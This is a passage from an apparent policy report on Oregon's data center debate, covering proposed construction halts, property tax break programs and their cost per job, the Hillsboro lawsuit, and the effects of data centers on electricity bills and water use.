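These figures come from a company that wants permits and a city that wants its revenue. TechRadar reported more than $5 billion in threatened private investment, while the court petition refers to $1.2 billion under negotiation. The two may not cover the same projects. ECOnorthwest's estimate of 2,630 operating jobs statewide suggests that most of the "thousands" of jobs would be in construction or at suppliers.

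A delay also does less economic harm than a cancellation. If a company builds in 2027 instead of 2026, the jobs and taxes still come, but a year later. Umatilla officials told TechRadar that the city's reserves were at historic highs and that existing services were unaffected, because the expected money had not yet come in. Their stronger point is that some developers may not wait. Omelchuck listed fast permits among the priorities of companies building AI data centers, so even a nine-month delay could send a project elsewhere. The city itself forecast some delays of more than two years.

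If projects do move, they may use dirtier electricity. Even some lawmakers who are skeptical of data centers worry that a long moratorium would push projects to states that allow the industry to run on coal and gas, according to The Portland Focal. Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon has more hyperscale data centers than all but one U.S. state* (2026) gives some support for this. It reports on a Harvard-led study that found Oregon's 56 hyperscale data centers used 11.1 terawatt-hours of electricity and caused 1.3 million metric tons of greenhouse gas pollution, while Ohio's 38 polluted more.

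Oregon's figures work out to an average of about 117 kilograms of emissions per megawatt-hour for data centers already running, compared with roughly 400 for a typical gas-fired plant. A new data center will not increase the output of Oregon's dams, so it may depend on a dirtier source of power than existing ones do. The Oregon Department of Energy has said that rising demand from data centers, along with federal cuts to clean energy policies, has put the state off track for its climate goals. Moving a data center from Oregon to Ohio would probably still increase emissions, but by less than the averages suggest.

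It is also becoming harder to know where the projects would go, and each state loses less by pausing as more states do the same. At least 15 states besides New York have considered a ban or moratorium. In September Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican whose state is among the leaders in planned data centers, told the state's environmental agency to "halt all permits sought by data centers" until officials had audited the projects seeking to join the power grid.

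Texas also shows that a governor's order may not stop much at first. Researchers at the nonprofit FracTracker Alliance counted 35 actions the Texas agency took after Abbott's letter that advanced data center projects, according to Texas Public Radio's *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged* (2026). Some were automatic approvals for clearing land. The agency said it had issued no permits for data centers, but it later suspended the automatic approvals.

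### Which kind of halt a "yes" supports

DHM's respondents could not have had most of these policies in mind, because Hillsboro acted the day before the interviews ended and Kotek's two orders came weeks later. Readers can only compare each policy with the poll question, which asked about a temporary halt on new AI data center construction as a position that elected officials in Oregon might take.

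Kotek's permit freeze is the closest match to the poll question. An elected official imposed it, it ends in less than a year, and it applies throughout the state. But it is broader than the question because it also covers non-AI data centers and expansions of existing ones. A respondent who wanted to stop AI but didn't object to a data center that processes card payments might have supported the pause DHM asked about and opposed the freeze. The poll also can't show whether voters approve of a governor acting by letter without a vote of the Legislature.

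Hillsboro's moratorium also fits, on a smaller scale. But it stops applications, so construction can continue for years at sites whose owners applied in time, which would probably surprise some supporters of a halt. The state-land order is weaker still. Most people who want to halt construction everywhere would presumably accept a halt on public land, though they might not think it was enough.

Some evidence from New York suggests that a halt can remain popular once it has specific terms. In August, a month after Hochul's order, a Siena University poll found that New York voters supported her moratorium on large data centers by two to one. DHM's poll found support of about 2.6 to one for a halt with no specified terms, but the difference between the two ratios means little because the states and the questions differ.

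The three-year moratorium is the hardest to defend with DHM's figures. Three years is temporary, but many people who agreed to "a temporary halt" may have been thinking of months. If everyone who strongly supported the halt backed the moratorium and everyone who only somewhat supported it opposed the moratorium, the result would be 49% in favor and 42% against. This is a rough test, since some strong supporters might also object to three years and some mild ones might not. Supporters would still lead, but without a majority and far below the 66% that the bill's backers might quote.

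## The tax breaks voters rejected: how they work and what they cost

DHM asked voters about tax breaks without naming a program or its cost. Oregon has three programs that cut property taxes for data centers. OPB's *Data centers emerge as new flashpoint between Kotek, Drazan* (2026) reports that data centers have received more than $400 million in tax breaks this year. None of the three programs has a separate category for AI data centers, so nobody can say how much of that money went to them.

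### How Oregon taxes a data center

Oregon's property tax applies to a data center's land, buildings and machinery, including the servers. Assessors estimate the market value of each. The taxable value is the lower of that estimate and a legal maximum that generally rises by 3% a year. Each local body that serves the site, such as the city, county, school district or fire district, then charges its own rate on the taxable value.

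Most of those rates are fixed, so when a data center is exempt, the local bodies collect less. But a district has to raise a set sum each year to repay its bonds, so exempting one owner from a bond tax slightly raises the bills of the others.

The Oregon Tax Court ruled that a subsidiary of Digital Realty had filed its exemption paperwork incorrectly for two data centers in Hillsboro. Without the exemption, the subsidiary owed $3.42 million in property tax for the 2024–25 tax year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Center's Property Tax Break Denial Affirmed by Oregon Judge* (2026).

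Because servers lose value quickly, a tax exemption is worth most in their first years. Suppose a company buys servers for $100 million and keeps them for five years, and their taxable value falls by $20 million each year. The yearly taxable values, in millions, are $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20, which add up to $300 million. The first three years account for $240 million of that, so exempting them would remove 80% of the tax the company would otherwise owe on those servers.

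### The three programs

Business Oregon, the state's economic development agency, compared the programs for the governor's advisory committee in a June presentation titled *Governor's Data Center Advisory Committee* (Albertine and Held, 2026). The table combines the presentation's figures with the conditions in state law.

| | Standard enterprise zone | Long-term rural enterprise zone | Strategic Investment Program |
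|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 to 10 years, but 3 at most for data centers | Up to 15 years | 15 years |
| What is exempt | All of the new buildings and equipment | All of the new buildings and equipment | The project's value above a set amount |
| Who approves | Local zone manager and county assessor | Local governments that sponsor the zone | County's governing body, then a state commission |
| Payments in return | School support fee in years 4 and 5, plus any local fees | Negotiated locally | Community service fee, plus anything the county negotiates |
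| Open to new data centers in late 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main counties for data centers | Washington, Multnomah | Crook, Morrow, Umatilla, Wasco | Morrow, Umatilla |

An enterprise zone is an area where new business investment can be exempt from property tax for several years. Oregon has 73 of them, 55 rural and 18 urban, according to McDonald (2026), in *HB 4084 C Staff Measure Summary*. A company in a standard zone pays no property tax on new buildings and equipment for three years, but it still pays tax on the land and on anything it already had there. Until June 2026, a company could get a fourth and fifth year by signing an agreement with the zone's sponsor before it started building or hiring, according to the Oregon Legislature's *HB 4084 B Staff Measure Summary*. A new law, House Bill 4084, then cut the limit to three years for data centers and raised it to ten for other businesses.

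State law requires few jobs in return. In a standard zone, a company generally must increase its employment there by 10% or one job, whichever is more. The pay rules for a longer exemption depend on location. In rural zones and smaller metropolitan areas, new employees' compensation must average at least 150% of the county's average wage, or 130% in some rural counties, according to the law printed in the Oregon Legislature's *A-Engrossed House Bill 4084* (2026). In a metropolitan area of 400,000 people or more, which includes Hillsboro, the sponsor sets its own conditions.

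A resident told the city council in June that Hillsboro requires average pay of at least 102% of the minimum wage ($16.62 an hour) for the first three years and 125% ($20.37 an hour) after that (Bartholomew, 2026, *Hillsboro residents push back on 'data center explosion'*). Business Oregon puts average pay in the industry at $213,000 a year. If that is roughly right, the city's rule has no effect on data centers.

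The long-term rural program gives the same full exemption for up to 15 years. A company must apply before it builds or hires, and it must meet minimums for investment, jobs and pay that vary by location. Local governments can also ask for annual payments.

The Strategic Investment Program exempts part of the value of very large projects. The first $25 million to $100 million, based on past thresholds that varied by project, stays taxable, and that amount grows by 3% a year. Under Oregon Revised Statutes 285C.609, a majority of the county's governing body must vote to request the exemption. The company then pays the county a quarter of the tax it saves, up to a cap of a few million dollars a year. For a project saving $20 million, a quarter would be $5 million, so the cap can determine the fee.

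### A worked example

The long-term rural program accounts for most of the cost, so this example uses its average data center project. Business Oregon reported 12 data center projects in the program, with $15.4 billion of investment and $233.6 million in taxes abated in one year.

| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $15.4 billion ÷ 12 | $1.28 billion |
| Tax due each year without the exemption | $233.6 million ÷ 12 | $19.5 million |
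| Property tax paid on the new property | Full exemption | $0 |
| Annual payments to local governments | Range from two actual agreements | $1 million to $4 million |
| Permanent jobs | 2,205 ÷ 14 | About 158 |
| Tax forgone per job, before payments | $19.5 million ÷ 158 | About $124,000 a year |
| Tax forgone per job, after payments | $15.5 million to $18.5 million ÷ 158 | About $98,000 to $117,000 a year |

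The payment figures come from a state study of tax incentives that Daily Tidings' *As Washington Cuts Data Center Tax Breaks* quotes. Google agreed to pay $1 million a year in The Dalles, after an initial $1.45 million. Amazon agreed to pay $4 million a year in Umatilla, plus another $750,000 a year for each data center after the fifth.

The job figure is the weakest part of the calculation. It divides ECOnorthwest's estimate of 2,205 operating jobs at data centers in eastern Oregon evenly among 14 projects, 12 in the rural program and 2 in the Strategic Investment Program. If some of those people work at data centers that pay full tax, the exempt projects have fewer jobs and the cost per job is higher. The average number of jobs per project is still consistent with Daily Tidings' statement that most sites have fewer than 200 permanent staff.

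The calculation also makes these assumptions:

- The 12 projects are similar enough for an average to mean something.
- The job and tax figures describe roughly the same year.
- Google's and Amazon's payments are typical of the program.
- Construction jobs don't count, because they are temporary.
- The company would have built the project without the exemption.

The last assumption matters most. If a company would have built elsewhere without the tax break, its county has given up no tax, because it would have had no data center to tax.

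Tax forgone per job appears to be much higher in Hillsboro. Data centers there are receiving $84 million in tax breaks this year, or nearly $300,000 per job, according to 1000 Friends of Oregon's *Petition for Writ of Review and Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which cites The Oregonian. 1000 Friends, a land-use group, used the figure in a lawsuit against the city. But the roughly 280 jobs it implies are plausible, because ECOnorthwest found only 425 operating jobs at data centers outside eastern Oregon.

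### Why the statewide totals differ

Published totals for all data centers range from about $305 million to $457 million a year, mainly because the cost rose quickly and the totals cover different years.

The higher figures come from Tax Fairness Oregon, a volunteer group that campaigns against the tax breaks. *Data centers are cut — for now — from a bill* (VanderHart, 2026) reports that the group put the cost at more than $457 million a year, up 38% from $330 million a year earlier. The group's representative, Jody Wiser, rounded the total to $450 million for the advisory committee, with $90 million in Hillsboro and $360 million in The Dalles, Prineville, and Umatilla and Morrow counties (Wiser, in *Its Time We Stop Giving Tax Breaks to Data Centers*).

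Business Oregon's figures for the three programs add up to $304.7 million. The agency presented them in June 2026, but they appear to be for the previous year. Its $39.1 million figure for standard zones is close to the $45 million The Oregonian reported for last year and well below the $85 million the newspaper reported for this year.

| Program | Business Oregon | Last year, from VanderHart | This year, from VanderHart |
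|---|---|---|---|
| Standard enterprise zones | $39.1 million | $45 million | $85 million |
| Long-term rural zones | $233.6 million | | |
| Strategic Investment Program | $32 million | | |
| Everything except standard zones | $265.6 million | $285 million | $372 million |
| Total | $304.7 million | $330 million | $457 million |

The VanderHart columns combine The Oregonian's figures for standard zones with Tax Fairness Oregon's totals, and the "everything except" row is the difference between the two. On this reading, Business Oregon's and Tax Fairness Oregon's figures for the same year differ by only about $25 million. Part of that gap probably comes from the Strategic Investment Program, for which Business Oregon reported the loss after subtracting payments from companies.

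OPB's figure of "more than $400 million" is consistent with the later year. In 2023, The Oregonian found that major tech companies were saving more than $150 million a year, according to Philomath News' *Oregon business property tax breaks cost schools $275 million last year*. That analysis covered a slightly different group of companies, but the cost has probably about tripled since.

The $275 million in that headline is what schools lost in a year to property tax breaks for businesses of every kind, so it should not be added to the data center totals or compared directly with them.

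### Who bears the cost

Cities, counties, and park, library and fire districts lose revenue when a data center inside their boundaries is exempt. A tax break in one place can also reduce the money available to every school district in Oregon, because the state counts local property taxes toward a statewide school funding system, as The Corvallis Advocate's *Oregon Offers Businesses Property Tax Incentives, they Cost Schools $275 Million* explains. Wiser estimates that schools lose $150 million of the $450 million.

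This arrangement gives local officials a reason to approve exemptions that are a bad deal for the state. When a data center opens in Morrow County, the county gets the jobs and the negotiated payments, while school districts across the state, including Portland's and Medford's, share the lost school revenue. If the county keeps the payments, that can make the problem worse, because its gain then comes partly at other districts' expense.

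Tammy Carpenter, a Beaverton School Board member and legislative candidate, made school budgets central to the case against the tax breaks. According to the petition, the Beaverton school district cut 88.5 licensed positions, closed an elementary school and still faced a $16.6 million shortfall for 2026–27. The tax breaks did not cause most of these budget problems. The $150 million is spread over the whole state, and the petition also describes decades of low state spending on schools.

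### House Bill 4084

The Legislature's pause on tax breaks came from a bill meant to expand them. Governor Kotek wanted House Bill 4084 to make Oregon more attractive to business, partly by letting standard enterprise zone exemptions run for up to ten years. Senator Jeff Golden planned an amendment to exclude data centers and cryptocurrency mining. Legislative leaders moved the bill to another committee before his could hear it, and Golden complained publicly.

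Kotek said in late February that she would not support safeguards against data centers in the bill. Representative Nancy Nathanson, a Eugene Democrat, then proposed a pause, and by March 2 Kotek's office supported it. The joint budget committee approved the bill that day, 21 to 1. Senator Janeen Sollman of Hillsboro, who lost the May primary to Myrna Muñoz, cast the only vote against it.

The bill passed the House 50–5 and the Senate 21–8, and Kotek signed it on March 31, according to PolicyRisk's *Oregon HB 4084* (2026). It took effect on June 5 and made two changes for data centers:

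- **A temporary pause.** No new data center project can get a standard enterprise zone exemption until 90 days after the 2027 legislative session ends, under the text in the Oregon Legislature's *House Amendments to B-Engrossed House Bill 4084* (2026).
- **A permanent limit.** When the pause ends, data centers can get three years of exemption in a standard zone but no extension.

The pause will probably last more than a year, though people often call it a one-year pause. If lawmakers use the full 160 days that a regular session normally allows, the session will end in late June 2027 and the pause will end in late September, almost 16 months after it began.

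Despite the pause, new data centers can still use the long-term rural program and the Strategic Investment Program, which account for about four fifths of this year's cost. Projects that already had approval also keep their exemptions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide*, 2026). A voter who heard in March that Oregon had paused tax breaks for data centers could easily have thought the issue was mostly settled.

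The Oregon Legislative Revenue Office's *Revenue Impact of Proposed Legislation* (2026) estimates that the permanent limit will save local governments about $27 million a year from 2030–31. That is about 6% of the current total.

DHM's poll did not define "data center," but Business Oregon had to define it to apply the law. Its temporary rule covers buildings whose main commercial purpose is storing, processing or transmitting data, including for AI, cloud computing and cryptocurrency. The rule excludes server rooms that only support a company's factory or laboratory.

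### The rush in Hillsboro

The bill passed in early March and took effect in June, which gave companies three months to apply under the old rules. Hillsboro received 17 applications from 8 companies in that time, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Q&A* (2026). The applicants included Adobe, CoreWeave, Dropbox, Flexential, NTT and QTS.

The 17 data center applications in Hillsboro covered 11 sites. Seven already had working data centers whose owners planned to reinvest, and the other four were vacant. Willamette Week's *Opponents Sue to Block 17 Proposed Data Centers in Hillsboro* (2026) incorrectly treated each application as a new data center.

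Some of the exemptions start many years after the contracts are signed. NTT signed six contracts in April for one property on Jackson School Road. The first covers 2036 to 2041, the next starts in 2038, and the last ends in 2051.

City officials say no building or machine can be exempt for more than five years, while critics say a property can have exemptions for decades. Both are accurate, because each contract covers a separate investment. When one exemption runs out, a company can have another in place for newer buildings or servers. The city requires owners to pay tax on equipment for at least one year before replacing it, but by then the equipment has lost most of its value.

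Hillsboro's main defense is that it had no choice. City staff say state law requires the city to approve any application that meets the rules in force when the company applies. The council could have set stricter local rules beforehand but did not. On June 9, after the deadline had passed, it asked staff to study changes to the zone.

### The lawsuit

On June 22, 1000 Friends of Oregon and 11 other plaintiffs sued Hillsboro, Washington County and three officials who handled the approvals: the city manager, the city's economic development director and the county's director of assessment and taxation. The other plaintiffs include Tax Fairness Oregon, Councilor Kipperlyn Sinclair and the Oregon Education Association, the state's largest teachers' union. The plaintiffs want the court to cancel the contracts and approvals.

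The plaintiffs first argue that city staff had no authority to promise exemptions that begin after the enterprise zone ends. Hillsboro renewed its zone in 2017 for ten years, and state law ends all existing zones on June 30, 2032. This seems a serious problem for the NTT contracts, the earliest of which starts in 2036. The argument is weaker against Adobe's contract, which covers 2026 to 2032.

The law requires a city to post the terms of such an agreement on its website for 21 days, and the plaintiffs' second argument is that Hillsboro didn't post the complete terms. City officials have said the law forbids them to publish a company's name or confidential information. That would explain a missing name but not other missing terms.

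The plaintiffs also dispute the claim that staff had to approve NTT. They argue that, for certain types of company, the law requires the city to find that the investment will significantly help the local economy and increase employment in the zone. They say NTT is that type of company, which would mean that approving it required the city to use its judgment.

Normally, if the plaintiffs won on procedural grounds, the city could correct its mistakes and approve the applications again. The plaintiffs argue that House Bill 4084 now prevents this. If they are right, the companies could lose exemptions worth many millions of dollars because of a missing web page.

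The county said only that it had reviewed the applications "consistent with the law" (Bartholomew, 2026, *Hillsboro data center fight heads to court*). The plaintiffs' lawyers did not yet have evidence for some of their claims, including the dates of the final approvals, but expected to find it.

### What supporters say Oregon gets in return

Amazon says it paid more than $70 million in taxes to Morrow and Umatilla counties in 2025 and employs more than 2,500 full-time staff in eastern Oregon, as KLCC reported. Senator Mike McLane, a Republican from Powell Butte, told colleagues that data centers had created hundreds of long-term jobs in Crook County and stabilized its economy. He wanted local governments, not the state, to decide which projects deserve a tax break.

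The $70 million is a lot of money for two rural counties, and most of it would presumably not exist without Amazon. But the figure isn't enough to judge whether the tax breaks were worthwhile, because Amazon didn't compare it with the tax it avoided. Wiser puts the annual cost of the breaks in the four main rural areas at $360 million, though that also includes breaks for Google, Meta and Apple.

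Amazon's job figure is higher than ECOnorthwest's for all data center companies in eastern Oregon combined. Amazon may have counted people who do other work, or the two counts may be from different dates. Business Oregon's statewide figure is higher still, at 7,600 jobs, nearly three times ECOnorthwest's 2,630. Based on Business Oregon's tax figure of $304.7 million, the tax breaks cost about $40,000 a year per job if there are 7,600 jobs, or about $116,000 if there are 2,630.

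Business Oregon also reported returns on investment to the advisory committee of 29.16 for standard enterprise zones, 6.24 for the Strategic Investment Program and 1.18 for long-term rural zones. Its slides don't explain the calculation, and the figures cover all participating businesses, not just data centers. Still, the lowest return by far was in long-term rural zones, where data centers received 97% of the tax savings.

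### Whether the tax breaks change where companies build

All of these benefits depend on how many data centers came to Oregon because of the tax breaks. To test this with the worked example, let *T* be the tax a project would owe each year, *F* the payments it makes instead, and *s* the share of projects that would have gone elsewhere without the exemption.

With the exemption, local governments receive *F* from every project. Without it, they receive *T* from the projects that would have come anyway, which is a share of 1 − *s*. During the exemption, they come out ahead only if:

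*F* > (1 − *s*) × *T*, or *s* > 1 − *F* / *T*

With *T* at $19.5 million, the exemption has to be the deciding factor for at least 79% of projects if *F* is $4 million, and at least 95% if *F* is $1 million. The threshold would be lower if the calculation included wages, other taxes, and the property tax that companies pay after the exemption ends.

Research on incentives in general suggests the real share is far below this. Timothy Bartik, an economist at the W.E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, reviewed 30 studies in 2018 and concluded that typical incentives changed the decisions of 2% to 25% of the companies that received them. At 25%, each job the exemption actually brought to eastern Oregon would cost about $494,000 a year in lost tax, four times the figure in the worked example.

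Data centers may respond to tax breaks more than most businesses do, because they can serve customers from far away and because taxes on servers are a large part of their costs. In 2019, the Virginia legislature's audit commission estimated that 90% of the data center investment that benefited from the state's sales tax exemption would not have come without it. If the same share applied in Oregon, a county that negotiated payments like Amazon's would gain, but one that accepted payments like Google's would still lose slightly.

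Unlike Virginia, Oregon has no sales tax. Wiser estimates that this has saved Amazon $3 billion on $39.3 billion of investment in eastern Oregon. The state could end its property tax breaks and keep that advantage. Wiser also notes that neither California nor Washington gives data centers a property tax break, though Washington exempts some of their equipment from sales tax. Wiser, a critic of Oregon's breaks, accepts that they helped bring data centers to the state but says it should have ended them ten years ago.

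Hillsboro's applications suggest that tax breaks now have less influence there. All 17 were for sites that a company already ran as a data center or had bought for one. The companies may have bought the land expecting an exemption, so this doesn't prove they would have built without it. But Hillsboro has other attractions that are hard to copy, such as its undersea cables.

The pause in House Bill 4084 could have tested whether companies needed the exemption. If they had kept building in Hillsboro without it, that would have been good evidence that they didn't. But the city stopped taking data center applications in July, and the governor froze state permits in October, so a drop in construction will be hard to attribute to taxes.

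### The prospects for ending the breaks

By late November 2026, lawmakers who disagreed about most other data center proposals seemed to largely agree on ending the tax breaks, according to The Portland Focal. On December 3, the governor's advisory committee recommended reducing the breaks instead, Baumhardt reported. Christine Drazan, Kotek's Republican opponent, had said in August that she would keep the existing breaks, but she lost the election.

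This is a large change since February, when the governor opposed even a partial exclusion. It also matches the poll better than the construction moratorium does, since more voters opposed tax breaks than supported a halt. However, DHM asked about offering breaks to attract data centers, which concerns future projects. It didn't ask whether the state should cancel exemptions it has already promised.

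Business Oregon counted 18 data center exemptions that local governments had authorized but that had not yet started, 10 of them in the long-term rural program. If the Legislature ends the exemptions in 2027 but honors those already authorized, the annual cost could keep rising for several years.

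## Electricity bills and water: what is known about the harms voters fear

In its published questions, DHM asked voters what they thought of data centers and which policies they wanted, but not why. The reasons given in the press come from other surveys, public hearings and political campaigns. One local source is the governor's advisory committee, which by September had received more than 700 written comments and heard nine hours of spoken ones. Jefferson Public Radio reported that about 90% of the commenters opposed data centers, and that they listed the cost of utilities more often than any other concern. But these people chose to comment, and few lived in the eastern counties with the most data centers. Their comments are a good guide to what opponents worry about, but not to how many voters share each worry.

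Some of these fears are better supported than others. Data centers clearly use a great deal of Oregon's electricity. Whether that raises household bills depends on who pays for new power plants and lines, and Oregon is still working out those rules. Data centers use a small share of the state's water but can use a large share of one town's. The dispute over polluted groundwater is the hardest to judge, because operators have disclosed little about their wastewater.

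### How much electricity data centers use

Data centers used about 23% of the electricity that utilities sold to customers in Oregon in 2025, according to the final version of the study by ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia. KLCC's *Oregon data centers by the numbers* (2026) reported this figure in September. The Lemelson Foundation, a Portland nonprofit, paid for the study.

The researchers estimated the 23% rather than measuring it with meters. Wirkkala and Ferreira explained the method to the advisory committee in July. They took the power capacity of each data center's computers from a commercial database and multiplied it by the share of that capacity in use. They then multiplied by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the electricity the whole building uses to the electricity its computers use. Finally, they multiplied by the hours in a year and reduced the result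 to account for hourly variation in demand.

For example, take a data center with 40 megawatts of computers, 70% of that capacity in use, a PUE of 1.25 and a reduction of 10% for varying demand:

40 × 0.70 × 1.25 × 8,760 × 0.90 = about 276,000 megawatt-hours a year

That would supply roughly 29,000 homes. If only 60% of the capacity were in use, the estimate would be a seventh lower, so the result depends on assumptions that outsiders can't check.

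The method gave 14.0 terawatt-hours for the whole state in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Other figures make this plausible. The Harvard-led study put hyperscale data centers alone at 11.1 terawatt-hours. Meta's Prineville campus used about 1.7 in 2024, according to *Data Centers and Water* (Cochran, Hildebrand and colleagues, 2026), a draft by researchers at Oregon's public universities for the advisory committee.

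Wirkkala and Ferreira expect data centers to use 24.8 terawatt-hours by 2030, an increase of 77% in five years. Estimates of what share this would be differ, mostly because they are based on different totals. The 23% figure implies that Oregon used about 61 terawatt-hours in 2025.

| What the 24.8 terawatt-hours is compared with | Total (terawatt-hours) | Data centers' share |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon's electricity use in 2025 | 61 | 41% |
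| Use in 2025 plus the growth of data centers | 72 | 35% |
| Use in 2030, with other demand growing too | 78 to 80 | 31% to 32% |

The July slides used the 2025 total in their chart of future years, which makes the share look too large. The best figure to quote is the 31% to 32% that Ferreira gave reporters in September. Baumhardt reported that data centers would take more than a third of Oregon's "total energy consumption," but the study measured only electricity, not the fuel burned in cars and furnaces.

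Any forecast for 2030 could be well off, since companies may cancel projects and the state may block them. But Bayer (2026), of the Oregon Department of Energy, showed that the state's total electricity use will rise by more than 25% by 2030 even if demand from technology companies grows half as much as in the department's main forecast. A study for 22 utilities by the consultancy E3 found that much of the Northwest's need for new power sources is unrelated to data centers, according to OPB's *Data center uncertainty is making power grid planning difficult, experts say* (2026).

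### How a data center can raise or lower other people's bills

Many of a utility's costs, such as those of its power plants and lines, stay the same however much electricity it sells. A new customer can therefore lower other customers' bills by sharing those costs, or raise them by making the utility build more.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. A data center then adds 250 million kilowatt-hours of annual demand, and every customer pays the same rate. The last column is for a household that uses 780 kilowatt-hours a month.

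| Situation | Fixed costs a year | Kilowatt-hours sold | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour | Household's share a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $100 million | 1 billion | 10 cents | $78.00 |
| Data center uses spare capacity | $100 million | 1.25 billion | 8 cents | $62.40 |
| Utility has to build, at $50 million a year | $150 million | 1.25 billion | 12 cents | $93.60 |
| Utility builds, then the data center closes | $150 million | 1 billion | 15 cents | $117.00 |

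At the old rate of 10 cents, the data center would bring in $25 million a year. Other customers gain if the utility can serve it for less than that, and lose if serving it costs more. The Regulatory Assistance Project, an independent group that advises on energy policy, explained the same rule to the advisory committee in June and said the risk is greater when the demand is speculative or the customer can leave early (Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee, *Data Center Advisory Committee Session 5*, 2026).

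Research from elsewhere in the country is mixed. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average rise in rates after a county got its first data center. In PJM, the power market that covers much of the mid-Atlantic, the wholesale price of keeping power plants available recently jumped, and E3 attributed about half of the increase to growing demand, mostly from data centers. But in Virginia, which has the world's largest data center market, E3 had found no evidence that households had been subsidizing data centers. The PJM price jump is a poor guide to what would happen in Oregon, which has no equivalent market.

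### The POWER Act

The Oregon Legislature passed the POWER Act in 2025 to keep data centers' costs off other customers' bills. It covers the state's three investor-owned utilities: Portland General Electric (PGE), Pacific Power and Idaho Power. The Oregon Public Utility Commission, which regulates their rates, is applying the law one utility at a time, starting with PGE.

The law applies to data centers that use more than 20 megawatts, according to OPB (2026). Under the law and the commission's order for PGE:

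- Large data centers form a separate class of customer with its own rates.
- Each class pays for new power plants and transmission lines according to how much its demand has recently grown.
- Data centers pay for most of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less.
- Larger ones sign longer contracts and pay a fee if they leave early.
- Those of 100 megawatts or more pay a surcharge that funds energy efficiency for households struggling with their bills.

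The rule on growth could matter most. Under it, if data centers accounted for 80% of recent growth but 25% of total use, they would pay for about 80% of the new equipment, instead of the 25% they would pay if the cost were split by total use.

Cochran and colleagues say the contracts last 10 to 30 years and the surcharge is one cent per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a data center drawing 100 megawatts all year would pay about $8.8 million a year in surcharges. Their draft gives 100 megawatts as the threshold for the whole customer class, but the commission's staff told the advisory committee that this threshold applies to the surcharge.

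The commission issued its PGE order in early May 2026, and PGE filed new rates on June 3. The commission then took an extra month to check the rates for errors, as OPB's *Oregon utility regulators delay PGE’s data center rate increase for a month* (2026) reported. The commission approved the rates on July 7, about two weeks before DHM began its interviews.

### What has happened to household bills

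The new rates raised what PGE's data centers pay by an average of 29% and cut residential rates by 1.3%, according to the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *PUC approves PGE rate updates resulting in higher bills for data centers*. A typical household saves about $1.91 a month. Other businesses also got small cuts.

The $1.91 is a rough measure of how much the old rates overcharged households, based on the commission's new way of dividing costs. The Citizens' Utility Board, a nonprofit that represents residential customers, thought the true amount was larger. OPB reported that, before the commission's review, the board said PGE's proposed rates would still overcharge households.

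*Portland General Electric's data center customers to pay more for electricity* (Samayoa, 2026) cites a utility watchdog group's estimate that data centers had been paying about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour while households paid close to 20. A 29% increase would raise the data centers' rate to a little over 10 cents. Delivering a huge amount of power to one site costs less than delivering a little to each of several hundred thousand homes, so the remaining gap doesn't prove that households subsidize data centers.

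Households may never notice the $1.91 saving. On July 31, three days after DHM finished its interviews, Samayoa (2026) reported in *Portland General Electric proposes to raise residential rates by nearly 4%* that the utility wanted to charge the average household another $8.33 a month from summer 2027, more than four times that saving. According to OPB's *Portland General Electric, Pacific Power residential rates to climb Wednesday* (2026), both utilities had already raised residential rates in the spring, when the commission's chair, Letha Tawney, linked the spending to protecting the grid from climate change.

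Voters were therefore right that their bills were going up, but data centers were only one possible cause. The fear that data centers will raise bills further is reasonable, and the size of any increase will depend on how well the new rules work. Bob Jenks, who runs the Citizens' Utility Board, told the advisory committee that data centers would not lower bills but might slow their growth if the state charged the centers properly.

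The POWER Act doesn't cover customer-owned utilities such as Umatilla Electric Cooperative in Hermiston, which serves much of Amazon's territory. Data centers have increased the cooperative's demand by more than 500% in a decade, according to Tualatin Life's *Data centers are driving demand for gas from Northwest utilities, reports find*. Its chief executive, Robert Echenrode, showed the advisory committee charts in which its residential rates stayed below wider benchmarks, and called the difference a "data center dividend." The cooperative requires its largest customers to obtain their own power so that other members don't pay for it.

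Echenrode was defending the cooperative's record, but the arrangement does address the main way data centers raise bills. It does less for the climate, because the cooperative has bought more power from gas and coal plants to meet the demand, and the Oregon law that requires cleaner electricity over time doesn't apply to it.

### Cooling water

Data centers use water mainly to remove heat. When the weather is cool enough, many blow outside air over the computers. On hot days they often use evaporative cooling, in which water absorbs heat as it turns to vapor. This works especially well in the dry air of eastern Oregon and takes less electricity than refrigeration, so a data center that uses less water may use more electricity.

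Up to 80% of the water such a system takes in can evaporate. The rest passes through the system several times and then goes to a treatment plant or another outlet. The table shows the main figures that companies, cities and researchers have given for Oregon.

| Operator and place | Water use | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Google, The Dalles | 361 million gallons in 2024 | About 3,700 local households |
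| Meta, Prineville | 70 million gallons in 2024 | About 420 local households |
| Amazon, a full campus of its latest design | 22 million gallons a year | |
| 18 data centers in Hillsboro | | 1.76% of the city's water supply |

The figures for Google and Meta come from Cochran and colleagues, who assumed that 80% of the water drawn for cooling evaporates, so they are partly estimates. Google used about five times as much water as Meta on a campus less than a quarter of the size. Google's site relies mainly on evaporation for cooling, while Meta's relies mainly on outside air.

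Amazon's total water use in Oregon is less clear. The Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's *Data Center Advisory Committee Session 2* (2026) gives it as "284 million for 2024," without a unit, and gives the company's rate of use as 0.16 liters per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a total in liters would mean Amazon used only about 1.8 terawatt-hours of electricity in Oregon, which is hard to believe of a company with 47 facilities there. A total in gallons would mean it used about 6.7 terawatt-hours, which fits the statewide estimate much better.

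Across Oregon, irrigated farming takes 78% of the water that people use, and public water systems, which supply most data centers, take 9%, so a ban on data centers would do little to reduce the state's total water use. Data centers can have a much greater effect on a particular river or aquifer, especially in summer. Amazon said it used almost all its cooling water between June and August, when rivers are low and farmers are irrigating.

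State law can add to the problem. Much of Oregon's summer river water is already claimed, so data centers usually buy from a city with old water rights that it hasn't fully used. When the city uses more, farmers and fish protections with newer rights may get less. Barrett Dash, a Morrow County farmer, told KLCC that he worried about competing with data centers for water, and the law allows such competition.

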